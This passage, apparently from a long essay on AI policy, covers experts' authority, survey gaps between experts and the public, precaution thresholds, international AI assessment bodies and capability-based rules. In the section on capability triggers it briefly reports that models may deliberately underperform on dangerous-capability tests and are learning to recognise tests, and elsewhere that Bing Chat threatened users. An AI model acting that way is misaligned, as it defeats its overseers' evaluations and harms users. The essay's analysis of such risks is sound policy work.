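The arrangement works only if experts have reasons to serve citizens' aims. Christiano's argument relies on experts who share the aims of a party or interest group, competition between rival groups, and penalties such as a damaged reputation. It also relies on people whose knowledge overlaps. An AI researcher can explain a result to a policy analyst, who explains it to a legislator, who explains it to voters. Much of the detail gets lost, often including what someone would need to choose between rival theories, but outsiders may still learn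 enough to notice serious mistakes.

These conditions are hard to meet in AI. Christiano warns that if one group pays for a field's expertise, the field may come to reflect that group's interests. AI companies employ many of the leading researchers and own most of the leading models. He thinks citizens can help correct such biases by supporting a variety of research and reporting experiences that don't fit the experts' theories. Nurses, for example, may notice that an AI system with excellent test scores makes dangerous mistakes on a busy ward.

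Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to pursue citizens' aims, whether or not citizens could tell. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he credits the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija with changing his mind. He now thinks citizens also need reasonable confidence that experts and officials are pursuing their aims, and a way to respond if they lose it.

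Inductive risk makes it harder to separate aims from means. A scientist who decides whether to call AGI "near" is also deciding how to weigh false alarms against missed warnings, and on Christiano's view citizens should make that choice. Citizens also need forecasts to choose their aims, since few people have a settled opinion about risks they have never heard of. The division of labor therefore works better if experts and citizens keep consulting each other than if citizens choose the aims once and leave the rest to experts.

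### Estlund on experts and bosses

Some people want to give experts power as well as a hearing. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out a well-known argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows these answers.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. The elite should therefore rule.

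Many democrats reject one of the first two premises, saying either that politics is only a matter of preference or that ordinary people know as much about it as anyone. The philosopher David Estlund rejects the third premise in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He accepts that some people know better than others what the government should do, but asks them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it a fallacy to infer from their knowledge that they may rule.

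Estlund applied this point to economists in a debate on the website Cato Unbound (2006). Even if economists know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and he thinks the government cannot expect those citizens to accept expertise as a justification for forcing decisions on them. Citizens have at least as much reason to doubt AI experts, who disagree widely about the future and often have financial interests in it. In a later contribution to the debate, *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund made clear that his question can sometimes have a good answer. For example, if an elected parliament passed a law that let a safety agency block dangerous AI models, the agency could point to that law.

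Policymakers can accept Estlund's objection and still defer to experts on forecasts. A minister who accepts a meteorologist's forecast does not give the meteorologist authority over her. An elected minister can also take an expert's advice about aims, as long as she makes the decision and voters can remove her. But the objection does rule out the claim that AI developers should write the rules, whether about aims or means, because they understand AI best.

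The philosopher Jason Brennan agrees with Estlund on this point. In an extract on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he says that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat but has no right to force a diet on him. He instead defends epistocracy because he thinks incompetent people should not have power over others. Someone might use this argument to justify taking votes on AI policy away from people who don't understand AI, without claiming that experts have a special right to rule.

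But someone would have to decide who counts as competent. Christiano objects that the standards would be partisan and that citizens would disagree about them. In AI, experts would disagree about them too. People who expect superintelligence soon might test for knowledge of instrumental convergence, while their critics might test for knowledge of how slowly factories adopted electricity.

### Lafont on blind deference

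Cristina Lafont, a philosopher of democracy, argues that citizens govern themselves only if they have some control over the content of the laws they must obey. They lack this control if they have to accept someone's decisions with no reason to expect them to match their own interests, values and goals. She calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government even if the decisions turn out to be correct.

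Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three ways in which deference might be blind:

| Kind of blindness | What the person lacks | Does it rule out self-government? |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Any reason to expect decisions that match their own values and goals | Yes |
| Reflective | Any reason at all to choose this decision-maker, apart from matching values | Yes |
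| Informational | Knowledge of the issue | No, if they have reason to expect decisions that match their values and goals |

A voter who knows nothing about machine learning can rely on a technical agency without deferring blindly, as long as she has reason to think it will decide as she would if she were well informed. But if she supports a company's plan to build superintelligence only because its researchers are more likely than she is to know what is right, her deference is politically blind, because for all she knows, they are willing to take risks with her life that she would refuse.

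The political theorist Robert Goodin asked whether citizens who most wanted correct decisions could still be governing themselves. Lafont thinks they could not, because people need to know the reasons for a decision to make it their own, and different reasons have different implications for their other beliefs. A citizen who accepts a ban on openly released AI models just because experts recommend it doesn't know whether the models are dangerous now or might be later, or whether the same reasoning would justify banning certain biology textbooks.

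This part of Lafont's view seems too demanding for many decisions. Most people don't know why their government allows one food additive and bans another, and they don't seem less free because of it. This part of the view is more convincing for decisions that could change most people's work or put their lives at risk. Lafont's main condition is easier to meet, since a citizen needs only some reason to expect decisions that match her values, and even a weak reason keeps her deference from being entirely blind.

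Lafont's objection applies to blind deference on aims and final policies. It doesn't apply to deference on forecasts, because they provide information without settling what the government should do. Forecasts that contain hidden value judgments, such as a statement that AGI is near, are more difficult. Before citizens rely on such a forecast, they need some reason to think that the expert worries about the same mistakes as they do.

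### How experts and the public differ

Surveys show that AI experts and the public often have different hopes and fears about AI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years.

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
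| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | Not given | 36.9% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Pew Research Center found a much larger gap in its latest comparison of the two groups, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fifty-six percent of experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

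The public's answers in that comparison date from August 2024, but Pew's newer surveys, which polled only the public, give similar results. In February 2026, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40% expected a negative one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). By June, 9% were more excited than concerned and 52% were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

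Pew and the institute got almost the same result for experts, but very different ones for the public. Pew's surveys represent all US adults, and about three in ten people in its February survey expected equally positive and negative effects on society. The people in the institute's public group answer forecasting surveys, which may make them less typical. Depending on the survey, an official could report that experts are 15.5 or 39 percentage points more likely than the public to expect a positive effect.

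Part of the gap comes from different forecasts rather than different values. The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the most important technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the most important of a century, such as electricity. Among people who had answered the same question the year before, experts averaged 8.06 and the public averaged 7.25. Someone who expects less from AI may see fewer benefits to weigh against its dangers.

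But the experts' answers also depend on how they weigh gains against losses. If the same experts answered both questions, at least

68.4% + 57.5% − 100% = 25.9%

of them expected AI both to make people worse at forming relationships and to have a positive effect overall. They must think that other benefits outweigh this loss. A citizen could accept all their forecasts and still think that no gain in productivity is worth a lonelier country. If a minister decides to speed up AI development because most experts expect it to do good, she is letting them make that judgment for everyone else.

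Experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the country, but according to the Benton Institute's summary of the comparison, similar shares of both groups want more control and regulation of AI. A minister who wants stricter rules may therefore find support in both.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and that about six in ten are not confident that US companies will develop AI responsibly. From 2024 to 2026, the share who lacked confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. During that time the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, so people may be judging the party in power more than its rules. Governments could help people judge the rules by publishing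 the forecasts behind each AI rule and the value judgments that led from those forecasts to the rule.

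## Making policy while experts disagree

A minister usually has to act on AI before the experts agree, but their disagreement matters only if it would change what she does. If one expert puts the risk of a disaster at 5% and another at 50%, both estimates give her reason to take a precaution that would be worthwhile even if the risk were 2%.

### When disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of size L, which otherwise has probability p. The expected loss without the safeguard is p × L, so the safeguard is worth having when

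p > C/L.

With C = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is 10%. A minister who relied on the 2023 survey's median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment would reject the safeguard, while one who relied on the mean of 16.2% would adopt it. With L = 100, the threshold falls to 1% and both would adopt it, without having to decide which figure is better.

People also disagree about C and L, partly because they have different values. If a minister thinks human extinction would be a million times worse than the cost of the safeguard, her threshold is one in a million. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify nearly any amount of precautionary spending.

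The formula also assumes that the safeguard always works. If it removes only a fraction e of the risk, the threshold rises to C/(eL). With C = 1 and L = 10, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth having only if the probability of disaster is above 20%, so the minister who relied on the mean should now reject it too. Experts may disagree as much about how well a safeguard would work as about how likely the disaster is.

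A country that loses money on a failed project can try something else, but no one can recall a dangerous AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The risk of permanent losses like this favors taking precautions early. But policies can also be hard to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early.

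A minister may also do better by waiting. Suppose half the experts put the risk at 2% and the other half at 30%, and a year of research would show which half is right. The average is 16%, so with C = 1 and L = 10 she should buy the safeguard if she has to decide today. If she waits, she has an even chance of learning that the risk is 30% and spending 1, and an even chance of learning that it is 2% and accepting an expected loss of 0.2. Her expected cost is

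0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6,

which is less than the 1 she would spend now. Waiting stops being worthwhile if the disaster has more than about a 4% chance of happening during that year. And the whole benefit comes from what she learns, so she gains nothing by waiting if nobody does the research.

### How assessment bodies report disagreement

Two international groups now collect the evidence on AI for governments. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate experts to advise him. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio has the final say on who writes the report and how they word it. The writers must state where experts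 agree, and where and why they disagree. Advisers who still object to the near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Contributors to the 2026 edition had very different expectations for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. A minister can therefore assume that the main camps had a chance to object to the text, but not that any of them agrees with all of it. According to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it, though the writers could reject their suggestions.

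The UN chose its panel differently. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. They serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. No country has more than two members, although American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A minister from a country without an AI industry may trust this panel more than one drawn mostly from the places where companies build AI.

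The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its first report, published in July, as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. A reader can't tell from this which members rejected which points. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested notes of dissent, which would have shown a minister whether the doubters questioned the danger, the timing or only the wording. It had also suggested winning political support by letting a council amend the text by a two-thirds vote, but the panel kept full discretion over its report.

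A group that writes by consensus may also agree on wording that omits something important. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He thinks this attempt at neutrality is itself political, because governments may copy the definition into policies that overlook who is responsible. He does find one passage sensible, in which the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

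### What they expect, and how sure they are

The Safety Report considers three courses plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off because developers run short of data or energy, it could continue at its recent pace, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The report's summary gives no probabilities. This is an honest description of a divided field, but a minister might take "plausible" to mean 5% or 50%, and her threshold for acting could easily lie between the two.

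The UN panel found that progress had not slowed and might be speeding up. It expects AI agents to handle real-world tasks in the short term, networks of agents and more capable robots in the medium term, and self-improving agents in the long term. It doesn't say when any of these periods begins or how likely each step is. The sequence sounds more certain than the Safety Report's three possibilities, although the panel also mentions shortages of energy and good data.

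The panel is more open about its uncertainty over economics. The forecasts it collected range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which AI automates all work, output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The subjects on which it says it can't yet draw confident conclusions include AI's effect on productivity across the economy and how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

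Climate scientists have a more exact way to express doubt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. It also gives words fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. AI assessors could adopt this vocabulary now. But they have nothing like the climate scientists' physical models, so their numbers would often rest on opinion, and a minister might trust those numbers more than they deserved.

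The IPCC's practice of making forecasts conditional on what governments do would be easier to borrow. In its 2021 assessment, the best estimate of warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.4°C with very low emissions to 4.4°C with very high ones. A minister can see from this how much depends on policy. Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasters to answer the same kind of question, such as how their predicted dates would change if investment or diplomacy were different. A minister who hears only that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some year doesn't learn whether anything she does would change that chance.

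Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This takes a lot of negotiation, but makes the findings harder for governments to disown later. Neither AI group needs such approval, so both can publish faster, but ministers can ignore their findings more easily.

Speed matters much more in AI. Cotra notes that the first IPCC assessment appeared 94 years after Arrhenius's estimate of global warming, and new ones have followed every six years or so. METR's latest doubling time for AI time horizons is 3.6 months. At that pace, the tasks that AI can complete become

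2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

times as long between one annual report and the next. Both groups therefore publish between editions. Bengio's team issued its second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that November, and the UN panel released a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face within months of the incident.

The two groups overlap, so their agreement does not amount to two independent confirmations. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were his senior advisers on the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report repeatedly. Both groups warn of an "evidence dilemma," in which governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act, but a minister shouldn't find this warning twice as convincing just because both groups give it.

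### Should rules wait for evidence?

Researchers disagree about how governments should handle that dilemma. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues accepted that governments should act on AI, but wanted strong evidence of a risk before any "highly committal" policy was adopted. They also called for research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information that is already in library books, restricting the chatbot protects almost nobody and makes it less useful to honest users.

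They wanted governments and researchers to gather evidence as well as follow it. They proposed a registry, tests of AI systems, incident reports and continued monitoring. Their four goals were to classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each, classify possible policies, and make a plan that matches policies to different circumstances.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence. They object that the four goals are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them, so someone who wanted to delay a law could always say the work was unfinished. They also think a government that demands too much proof before acting may never get it, because AI companies hold so much of the evidence.

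Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant launched in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report explaining them, so other researchers couldn't learn what had gone wrong. They attribute this to ordinary incentives rather than unusual bad faith, since a company has little to gain by publicizing its own failures.

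The evidence that reaches governments may be lopsided too. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults an ethnic group, but they have much more difficulty measuring the subtler associations it makes. Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

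Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to companies that the article did not list. A note was later added to the article that some authors had other affiliations, without giving details.

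The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. By 1965 researchers had already produced strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, so people who asked for more were ignoring existing evidence. No one has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a person can ask for it in good faith. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the 2024 article more carefully, but they don't refute it. Cotra, who is very worried about AI, also wants to keep the expectation that policy be based on science.

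Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they distinguish rules that restrict AI from rules that help people learn about it. They describe 15 aims for rules that help people learn, and think that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more to meet them. Such rules usually cost little, so by the C/L formula a small risk is enough to justify them. It makes little sense to demand proof of danger before requiring companies to disclose their records, since the records might contain that proof. Rules of this kind also strengthen the case for waiting before adopting stricter ones, because a government will learn more in the meantime.

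California has followed roughly this path. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, partly because it addressed dangers that no one had yet observed. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. People who think SB 1047 went too far can support SB 53, and so can people who think SB 53 doesn't go far enough. Despite the dispute, Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

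Governments still have to judge the evidence that people send them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US rules, distinguishes issue advocates, who select evidence that points toward one policy, from honest brokers, who present a range of views and widen the choice of policies. Companies can also gain control of a decision by sending officials more technical material than they can review. A minister who asks for more evidence should therefore pay for enough staff to read it.

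### Measures that suit several futures

A minister can also look for policies that don't require her to decide which expert is right. Sarma and colleagues, who checked and revised an AI-written first draft of their report, give priority to measures that are worth having on any timeline, such as staff who can evaluate AI systems. But they warn that badly designed rules can favor large companies over startups, and that nobody can count the inventions such rules prevent.

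Here is a simple case with invented costs.

| Policy | Cost if AI advances quickly | Cost if AI advances slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Test models and require incident reports | 60 | 2 |
| Impose strict limits now | 20 | 30 |

Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if the chance of rapid progress is below about 5%, testing and reporting have the lowest if it is between about 5% and 41%, and strict limits have the lowest if it is higher. A minister who accepted Erdil's 20% would choose testing and reporting, and so would one who averaged it with 60% for Kokotajlo to get 40%. A minister who trusted Kokotajlo alone would impose strict limits.

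The EU's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU to report serious incidents. If AI advances slowly, officials will learn from these reports which medical or hiring systems keep failing. If it advances quickly, they may notice that agents have begun to evade instructions before an agent does something worse.

The rule's weakness is that a report comes after the harm. It can help prevent a second accident, but not a first one so large that nobody recovers from it. The duty to report also begins only when a company puts a system on the market, so the rule would not require anyone to report an AI that first becomes dangerous while doing research inside a laboratory. Measures that people with very different forecasts can accept are often mild, and the people who expect the worst may be right that mild measures are not enough.

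### Rules that depend on what AI can do

A government can instead decide in advance what it will do if AI reaches a certain level of ability. Lawmakers who expect AGI in 2030 and those who expect it in 2060 could both vote for such a rule, because each group expects it to take effect when it is needed. Many AI companies have made similar promises about their own models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 of them published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as they build more capable systems. But the UN panel points out that developers still choose their own thresholds, and no one outside the companies checks them in a standard way.

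Under the US framework of June 2026, the National Security Agency tests models' hacking abilities to decide which ones the framework covers, so developers don't control the threshold. Officials don't need a forecast to apply this rule.

But they do need the test to work and to happen soon enough. A company has to build a model before anyone can test it, and its staff may be using the model by then. If the test reveals a serious danger, the government's 30 days of early access may be too short to repair the software that the model could attack. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. The UN panel warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, whether instructed to or on its own. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer can decline to submit a model.

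Triggers come too late whenever AI improves faster than a government can respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person a month (about 160 working hours), and a government needs a year to put its defenses in place. At METR's latest pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so the government has to start when they reach 16 hours. Public models had already reached 27 hours at a 50% success rate by November 2026, so a parliament that began writing this rule today would have missed the trigger.

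Lawmakers could set the threshold lower, but then they would act on more false alarms. They would also have to decide which abilities are dangerous and how long a response takes, and they would probably ask AI experts about both. Lawmakers who use a trigger therefore need to defer less to experts about dates but more about thresholds.

For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and no single success changed policy much. They would rather have officials reconsider their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it does more than half of AI research. This is more flexible, but a government that has promised only to reconsider can easily do nothing. It could commit in advance to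 modest steps, such as hiring more testers, and let ministers decide whether to take drastic ones.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People can sometimes support the same rule for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend this to two groups that often compete for policymakers' attention, one worried about AI's present harms and the other about its long-term dangers. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on what to do and leave their deeper dispute unresolved. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights made an agreement of this kind. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit cases where the dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

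Stix and Maas think experts influence policy more when they act together. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defenses agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with both American officials and Soviet scientists, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In 1975, biologists who were worried about the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards, and their openness helped inform policymakers' discussions. But nanotechnology researchers argued publicly in 2003 over what the technology could do, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to get politicians involved in developing it responsibly. These three cases suggest that policymakers find it easier to act on a shared proposal than on a dispute they can't judge, though they don't prove that unity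 caused the different outcomes.

California's bot disclosure law is a small example of a rule that people could support without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. Since 2019, the state has banned using a bot to deceive people online about whether they are dealing with a machine, if the aim is to sell them something or influence their vote. People who worry about fraud today and people who fear that future AI will manipulate whole populations can both support this.

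Such an agreement can break down when circumstances change. The law covers accounts that run almost entirely without a person, so it doesn't apply if someone has AI write a thousand persuasive messages and posts each one by hand. A supporter who cares about fraud may be satisfied, since a person is responsible for every message, but one who fears mass manipulation will want to extend the law. The supporters never agreed on the law's purpose, so they can't use it to decide what the law should cover next.

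Stix and Maas name this brittleness as one limit of their proposal. They also warn that people who agree too early may stop arguing before they find a better policy, and that they may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be "responsible." To avoid vagueness, they propose tying every agreement to a specific measure.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) shows that a broad group can agree on which safety research deserves priority. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies helped to produce its list, along with people from governments and civil society. Research funders can use the list whichever forecast they believe. But restrictions are harder to agree on than research, and a company that supports more safety research may still fight a rule that would delay its next model.
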